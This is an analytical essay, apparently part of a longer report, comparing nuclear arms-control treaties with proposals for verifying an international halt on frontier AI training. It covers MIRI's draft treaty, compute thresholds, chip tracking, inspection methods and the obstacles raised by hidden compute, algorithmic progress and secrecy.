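Many governments make this charge against the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, every party agreed in Article VI "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

The article sets no date for disarmament. Governments of the nuclear states have tended to argue that it obliges them to negotiate but not to succeed, and that it ties nuclear disarmament to a general disarmament that nobody expects soon. The treaty's preamble partly supports them, since it refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". Larkin reads the same passage as proof that the parties intended complete elimination. In 1996 the International Court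 of Justice advised unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude such negotiations, but its opinion was not binding.

In 2000 the nuclear states gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They can also point to a fall in the number of warheads worldwide, from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to, by Sliwon's count, about 16,000 in 2015. But most of the reductions resulted from the end of the Cold War, and all five recognised nuclear states are modernising the weapons they have left. Sliwon writes that the failure of the step-by-step approach has caused "feelings of betrayal and resentment" among states without nuclear weapons.

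The order of the bargain helps to explain why. The non-nuclear states did their part at the beginning, under inspection, while the nuclear-armed states had no deadline for theirs. The non-nuclear states had some leverage in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and the parties had to decide whether to renew it. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for a set of principles and regular reviews. The reviews of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

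The Non-Proliferation Treaty has still been worth having. Only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, and Larkin argues that abolition would be harder if the number were growing. So the treaty probably makes complete disarmament easier to achieve, but it gives the states that would have to disarm little reason to do it.

### Prohibition before verification

Frustration with Article VI helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments voted to adopt in July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, which may not make, possess, test, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory.

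The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reverses the usual order. It prohibits the weapons first and leaves most of the verification for later. Parties without nuclear weapons keep at least the international safeguards they already have. A nuclear-armed state can disarm and then join, as South Africa did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or join first and destroy its weapons under a plan with a deadline. In 2022 the parties set that deadline at ten years, extendable by up to five. An international authority would verify the destruction, but the parties have not yet chosen one.

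Supporters of this order wanted to make nuclear weapons as shameful as biological and chemical weapons, which treaties already banned. They thought that waiting for the nuclear states would give those states a veto over the rule. They also thought that diplomats from countries without warheads could not sensibly design warhead inspections, and that the nuclear states would have to negotiate the details anyway.

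The United States, Britain and France replied that the treaty ignored why states rely on nuclear deterrence and would not remove a single weapon. Other critics objected that it does not require the stricter inspections many countries have accepted since the 1990s, which give inspectors more access to undeclared sites. They also feared that stigmatizing nuclear weapons would put pressure on democracies, where people can campaign freely, but hardly any on Russia, China or North Korea. Sweden, Myrdal's country, voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign it.

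As its critics say, the 2017 treaty has not yet removed a weapon. But the step-by-step approach has not produced a new nuclear arms reduction treaty since 2010, and the 2017 treaty does not prevent anyone from negotiating one. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the 2017 treaty does little to restrain a state that wants the weapons. A nuclear government that decided to disarm could use its legal framework, which would save some time, but rival states would still want an inspection system, and nobody has designed one.

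### When does a first step lead to a second?

START led to a successor within a few months of expiring, but New START has so far led to none, although its inspections worked well for nine years. Good procedures therefore seem to help mainly when governments already want another agreement. In 2009 both presidents wanted lower limits, and both stood to lose information about the other's forces. By 2025 Russia was fighting a country that the United States had armed, and Washington was increasingly worried about China. Sliwon observes that progress in SALT was as much a sign of better relations as a cause of them.

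Each side also needs something left to trade. Russia and the United States both had large forces to bargain with after START. The states without nuclear weapons had little to offer after 1995, since they had already given up the weapons and the option of letting the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. An expiry date can preserve leverage, but, as with New START, the limits disappear if nobody agrees on a replacement.

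A second agreement is more likely to be useful if the parties to the first at least count the things it doesn't limit. If the SALT negotiators had found a way to exchange reliable warhead numbers in 1972, they might not have stopped the build-up, but they would have had a baseline for stopping it later. Governments could similarly declare their tactical weapons now, before they try to reduce them.

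The remaining condition is that the first step survives a quarrel between the parties. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still carry out several Cold War agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as warning each other before missile launches. It suggests that China join them, and that all three might later observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, though it warns that the limit could become unstable without verification. Launch warnings have probably lasted because they are easy to give and require no foreign inspectors. For the same reason, they reveal little about a government's intentions. New START's inspections revealed more, and they were the first part of the treaty that Russia refused to resume.

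## What would have to be checked in a halt on frontier AI?

The New START negotiators could reuse START's definitions and inspections, but governments that wanted to halt frontier AI would have no earlier treaty to borrow from and would first have to decide what to count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, attempted this in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, think AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and they want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe its numbers as guesses.

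### What the draft forbids and allows

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The draft therefore restricts training runs, chips and research, which inspectors could at least look for.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections under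 a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list.

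These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. By the middle of that year, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using them. Developers have published the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) of many of these models, so no treaty could recall them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

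The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100 processor. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Chips would count together if they were in the same place, had a fast connection between them or worked on the same task. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. After that they would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

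The rules cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay legal. The Technical Body could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

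The treaty would have no end date. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Although MIRI's draft is a halt, its inspectors would spend most of their time checking compliance with limits. One photograph of a working AI data centre would prove a violation of a ban on AI chips, but the same data centre could be legal under MIRI's terms, so inspectors would have to find out what it was computing. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, giving others a long time to respond. They decided against it because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors could monitor the chips.

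### From operations to chips

An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one manages 400 trillion useful operations, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The time needed to reach the ban is then

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 16 chips could do it in about five years. Reaching the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would take about 289 chip-days, or 18 days for 16 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days for 16 chips because they assume somewhat higher efficiency and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. On their assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

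The next table extends the calculation. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling and other equipment. The last column gives MIRI's own estimates of how hard each site would be to find.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3 days | 9½ months | Starting to get difficult |
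| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The 16-chip rule works reasonably well against someone who stays just below it, because they would have to keep a training run going for five years to break the ban. A cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying, because it could break the ban in a month and MIRI isn't sure that anyone would find it.

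At large declared sites, inspectors would know where the chips are but have very little time to catch a banned training run. Ten thousand chips could finish one in three days. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the run could be over before the explanation arrived. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor these sites continuously.

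Passing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself be a breakout, since dozens of existing models have done so. MIRI set the limit low to leave a margin. A secret project would need 1,000 chips for about eight years, or 100,000 chips for 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger site would be easy to find. This resembles Harold Brown's "double bind", in which cheating small enough to hide would not matter much. The argument holds only as long as developers need enormous amounts of compute to build a dangerous model.

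### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a non-peer-reviewed working paper from the RAND think tank, separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. Inspectors have to confirm that a data centre did what its operator claims and that its models obey the rules. They also have to rule out extra work at known sites and find any hidden sites. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of known data centres would not make up for a poor search for secret ones.

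*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led overview by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as developers being able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The readiness column below follows these two overviews and MIRI's draft, so it describes the position in 2025.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness in 2025 |
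|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Who received each chip | Chips sold earlier or smuggled | Sales records exist, international tracking proposed |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site computes | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether a building holds AI chips | Most of what the chips compute | Standard in other treaties, proposed for AI |
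| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Work hidden by flaws or tampering | Some on sale, not yet secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that creates little traffic | Proposed, built from familiar technology |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether declared work is real and complete | Small amounts of extra work | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, plans and false declarations | Small projects with loyal staff | Could start quickly |
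| National intelligence | Possible evidence of any violation | Whatever a state hides well | In use |

Tracking new chips is one of the easier tasks because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes one of the machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory they use. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a declared site. China has a growing chip industry of its own, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories.

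Chips already in use are harder to account for, as existing stocks of nuclear material were by 1955. MIRI would start with several years of sales records and require owners to report their clusters. The problem would also ease a little with time, because AI chips usually last only a few years, whereas nuclear explosive material stays usable for decades. Harack and colleagues add that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover some gaming processors too.

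Satellites can find the largest data centres from their size, heat and electricity supply. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint and its own electrical substations. A government could try to disguise one as another heavy user of power, such as an aluminium smelter, and MIRI suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to rule this out. Much smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement to their main methods.

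An inspector inside a building can tell at once whether it is a data centre. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it. MIRI could easily change the rule, though the two governments might prefer it as it is.

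### Finding out what the chips are doing

The simplest thing to check is whether chips are switched off. The draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't monitor well enough, and inspectors could confirm that the chips are off with existing methods. Owners would lose the use of those chips until better monitoring methods were ready.

A slightly less drastic method is to slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, at least with the methods of 2025. A data centre with slow cables could therefore answer users' questions but not train new models. This method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts research into doing so.

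Governments that wanted to allow some training would need to check the work itself. The owner would not want to show its model or its customers' data to a foreign inspector. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this problem:

1. While the chips work, trusted equipment converts the data and code into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.
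2. The owner sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the string and tests whether the work followed the rules.
4. The governments see the result of the test but not the data.

This is an information barrier, like the sealed boxes for checking nuclear warheads, and both sides again have to trust the equipment. One option is to use features inside the AI chips, some of which already offer confidential computing. This protects data during processing and can help to prove which code the chip ran. But a Chinese official might reasonably distrust a security feature designed by an American company, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

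Adding new features to chips would also be slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could resist attack by a capable state. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips, or engineers would have to modify old ones. MIRI hopes this would take only another year or two.

The alternative is to attach separate devices. A network tap records the data passing between chips and checks them against the declared work. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both governments could inspect its design or make it together. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of concentrated work. That seems optimistic, since they also say the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need some redesigned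 hardware around the chips.

Power sensors would help inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared calculations on a trusted computer and compare the results. They would then use the site's power consumption to estimate how much work it had done in total, and compare that estimate with the declared amount.

Small errors in measuring computation matter a great deal. Suppose inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips can estimate the total to within 5 per cent. The owner could use the equivalent of 500 chips for secret work without exceeding that margin, and 500 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days. Combining several kinds of monitoring at the site would reduce the problem, because the secret work would also have to evade the network taps and the staff.

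Baker and colleagues mainly studied AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit in MIRI's draft. They found that governments could eventually verify such large projects, but this does not show that the same methods would catch a violation just above 10²⁴ FLOP, let alone an undeclared run at 10²² FLOP.

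The two overviews broadly agree about timing. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers make much more progress. The five years would begin only when governments started paying for the work, so the estimate does not mean the tools will be ready by 2030.

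### Asking the people involved

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner. The draft would protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent abuse.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with 10 people. With 100 people it rises to 87 per cent.

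The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on this arithmetic. It had an enormous staff, yet about 16 years passed between its expansion and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection. Many employees may not have known what their work was for. A police state can also choose loyal people and frighten the rest, so their decisions to report would not be independent of one another. However, AI researchers who believed that a secret project could kill their own families might be more willing to report it than Soviet biologists were.

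The overviews differ on how far an agreement could rely on such methods. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews or national intelligence could each verify compliance alone if governments implemented them fully, although they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Harack and colleagues consider methods based on personnel useful alongside others but too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, and the Soviet case supports this more cautious view.

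Intelligence agencies can look for every kind of violation without the other side's permission. But they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else, as in the American dispute with Russia over the INF Treaty.

### Why research is harder to check than training

If the draft limited only the size of training runs, researchers could keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²². Sixteen hidden chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved roughly two years' worth of compute on its own.

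In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher, who co-wrote the draft, examines how governments could verify a ban on such research. He lists 28 measures, five of which he does not count as verification in the usual sense. He leaves open exactly which research a treaty should ban.

A training run at the limit takes many chips, but an experiment may need very few. Scher reports an analysis of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, eight chips could perform that much work in under four days. Such experiments would fall below both the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters and its threshold for monitored training. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster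 of this size.

Inspectors would also have to judge what the research is for. They can compare the size of a training run with a limit in the treaty, but they can't measure an idea this way. An experiment meant to improve medical software might also show how to train better general-purpose models. The ban on biological weapons raises the same difficulty because it too depends on purpose. In addition, a researcher can remember a short piece of code or a useful technique without keeping any physical evidence of it.

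Other features of AI research make a ban easier to check. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of people at most matter to frontier development. Most of them presumably want to avoid prison, and he guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, one year's progress would take ten years even at 10 per cent. But the researchers who continued might be unusually determined, and they could try the most promising ideas first, so progress might not slow that much.

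Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more compute. One of Scher's most promising measures is therefore to have inspectors review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. A group that had discovered something on a few hidden chips would risk exposure if it used the discovery at a large declared site. The review would not help if the group also had a large secret site.

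Scher favours automatic checks on the code of companies that declare themselves, and on what their AI models are doing. A checking program could look for banned work and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors would not read everything the company wrote. Someone would have to check that the company ran the program on all its code and that nobody had found a way to fool it. Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. These already exist, but the automatic checks on chips need much more development.

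Some of the other measures would be very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal devices, and undercover operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

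AI systems may soon make the problem considerably harder. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not good enough at AI research to speed up the development of superintelligence by much, so the draft focuses on preventing new models and allows people to keep running old ones. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect.

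If so, inspectors would also have to check what people were asking finished models to do. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone with a copy of a capable model could run it at a hidden site. Governments might try to prevent developers from creating such models. Scher suggests, for instance, that they might limit code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require the finished model to do badly on tests of AI research. But current tests cannot establish the full extent of what a model can do, and such rules would come too late for capable models that already existed.

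Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, which would make some checks easier to accept, but it would not help to find a secret project. Today such a project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and any of them might report it. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project may need only the chips and a few people to maintain them, so fewer people would be in a position to report it.

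## Do verification problems block a halt on frontier AI?

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, thinks verification is one of the main obstacles to a halt. In June 2026, its paper *When AI builds itself* set out the conditions for a credible pause. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects this to be harder than past arms control because training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, chips have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The company said that if the means of verification existed, it would expect to slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so.

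Goldstein (2026) replied that Anthropic had understated the barriers, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thinks nobody could enforce a pause without controlling and physically monitoring the AI chip supply chain. He also points out that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, which is determined to close the American lead in computing power and which he thinks is unlikely to agree to a pause.

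Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

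Only his worry about authoritarian states depends on verification. If inspectors could show that Chinese developers had stopped too, a halt would not let China get ahead. His other reasons concern whether a halt is worth having, so better inspection would not address them. His statement is also hard to reconcile with the position of his company, Anthropic, which in June wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

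The claims about verification come down to four objections: countries could hide compute, better algorithms would make limits on compute ineffective, inspectors would learn too many secrets, and there is too little time.

### Hidden compute

*AI 2040* gives the most confident reply about hidden compute. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it Plan A because it recommends the scenario rather than predicts it. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race, let development continue slowly and in the open, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Plan A is therefore pacing followed by a temporary halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes limitations of a complete and permanent pause and supports continued research on aligning and controlling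 AI.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, claims that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, gives a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The reasoning is that most AI chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nobody has tested the estimate by carrying out the search, and it depends on customer records showing where chips ended up.

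Smuggling is a good test of those records, because American export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to falsify them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. The range is wide because most smuggling probably goes undetected. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

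The 98.5 per cent figure could still be right, because chips missing from American records may be easy for the Chinese government to find. Selling such chips is legal in China, and many of them may be in large data centres. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them. But the United States would then rely on China's declaration for chips missing from its own records, and the purpose of verification is to check that declaration. The estimate is therefore more convincing if China cooperates than if it intends to cheat.

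How much the missing chips matter depends on the agreement. If 660,000 chips were 3 per cent of the world's compute, 1.5 per cent would be 330,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in nine days. They would draw about 230 megawatts, so they would be easy to find if they were all in one place. But a careful cheat could spread them over 330 buildings with 1,000 chips each, and MIRI isn't sure inspectors would find sites that small.

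Kokotajlo replies that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That is plausible in the early years of Plan A, while the open projects are advancing with almost all the world's compute. It is less reassuring during a halt, such as the pause that begins in 2035, because the open projects then stop advancing and a slow secret project can eventually overtake them.

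Plan A would make new chips easier to track than old ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell the chips. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the verification hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. If that is roughly right, cost is not much of an obstacle to monitoring large sites.

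### Better algorithms

A treaty that only capped compute would be a form of pacing rather than a halt, because researchers can keep getting more from the same compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that capability would keep rising even if the cap were below the size of today's training runs.

The speed of this improvement is uncertain. In the most widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what now takes 10²⁶.

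| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |

A cap could therefore lose most of its effect in under three years or last for nearly eight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most past gains to a few changes, above all the switch to the transformer, that help large models much more than small ones. If so, models under a strict cap would improve more slowly than the table suggests, and the cap would last longer.

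All these estimates cover years when researchers could work freely. Scher guesses that a ban on research might cut research effort to a tenth or less. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.4 years in the table would become several decades.

AI systems that do research, however, could make a compute limit erode faster. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model achieved a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these are not speedups of real training runs, so they are weak evidence of how fast a compute limit would erode. But they show that AI is taking over the kind of small experiment that inspectors are least likely to find.

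Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it use more compute on each answer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign but not a permanent measure of capability. The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the approach altogether, arguing that arms control's methods of counting and capping do not suit a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This seems only partly right, because inspectors can count chips and factories, as they once counted missiles, but cannot know how much capability a given number of chips will provide in five years.

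Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute limit every year or two, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the treaty, and those are harder to find. Hidden compute therefore becomes a bigger problem over time. This doesn't prevent a halt from starting, but a halt that relied on compute limits alone would probably not last a decade.

### What inspectors would learn

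Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks that fixing one verification problem can make another worse. So better technology may not ease the trade-off between transparency and security, even though remote sensors and automatic analysis can replace some visits by inspectors.

He considers an agreement weaker than a halt, in which the United States and China would go on developing AI but declare every large training run in advance and let monitors check it. Even if each data centre reported only how many of its chips were working and how busy they were, a year of those figures could show how often a laboratory ran large experiments and how reliable the country's computing was. An analyst who combined them with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers might work out when the next model was due. The other side could also store the figures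 and analyse them later with better AI, so a government would have to consider what they might reveal then.

That fear starts a cycle. A government worried about spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it can also make agreement harder because it helps them learn other things. The test-ban talks followed part of this pattern when decoupling gave opponents a reason to demand more inspections, which increased Soviet fears of espionage.

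Daley thinks governments could slow this cycle but not end it. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they technically separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what was collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley also suggests that both sides jointly test possible ways of cheating, under agreed assumptions, so that opponents can't raise a new theoretical loophole each time a deal is close.

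In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", which would largely give up on keeping secrets from inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI systems could search this material for possible violations. Many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so inspections could start without new technology. Inspectors could check quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct research without human direction.

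One response to the concern that inspections would expose company secrets is that AI companies already keep hardly any from a capable government. Employees move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. If rivals can already steal most of what matters, inspections would reveal little more.

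This argument is reasonable for training methods, but AI companies and data centres hold other secrets. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government might tolerate the theft of an algorithm and still refuse to let foreigners read its defence contractors' messages. Stealing secrets also takes time and often yields only part of what a thief wants. Whole-lab inspection would reveal nearly everything at once, and the leading country would give away more than it received.

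Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan with the way American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors saw much less than inspectors would under the plan, because covers hid the warheads' design. The closest precedent for reading a rival's internal messages is probably the UN inspection of Iraq, which Iraq obstructed even though it had just lost a war.

Whole-lab inspection, however, weakens the claim that a halt has to wait for years of engineering, because two governments that were frightened enough could use it almost immediately. It would not find a secret project outside the inspected companies. To detect one, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellites and electricity data.

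Secrecy causes the most difficulty for agreements with detailed rules. Inspectors have to understand an experiment to judge whether it counts as banned research. If a treaty required owners to switch off their training clusters, inspectors could confirm this without learning what the clusters had been used for. A strict halt can therefore expose fewer secrets than a limit, although the owners lose much more.

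### Time to prepare and time to respond

Anthropic notes that it took decades to build earlier verification systems, such as the one for the INF Treaty, and the trust they needed. "We don't have that long," it writes. Daley similarly describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban.

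*The scramble*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments in a crisis will use whatever verification they have. It compares a future AI emergency to the Cuban missile crisis and predicts that officials will rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export data rather than wait for better tools. This seems likely, but crude methods suit a short halt better than a long one. A government might accept a lot of uncertainty for three months while it worked out what to do next, but it would probably want better evidence before accepting the same risk for five years.

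In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe another timing problem with a long halt. In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. Learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, and its own research supplies the rest. If only the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn as the gap closes.

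If both countries pause, neither improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep building data centres to serve customers, and in Gan's example their compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, their research capacity doubles every 12 months. A follower that starts cheating after two years has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, so it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. That catch-up time is the leader's response window, which has shrunk by about half even though both countries kept the agreement until then.

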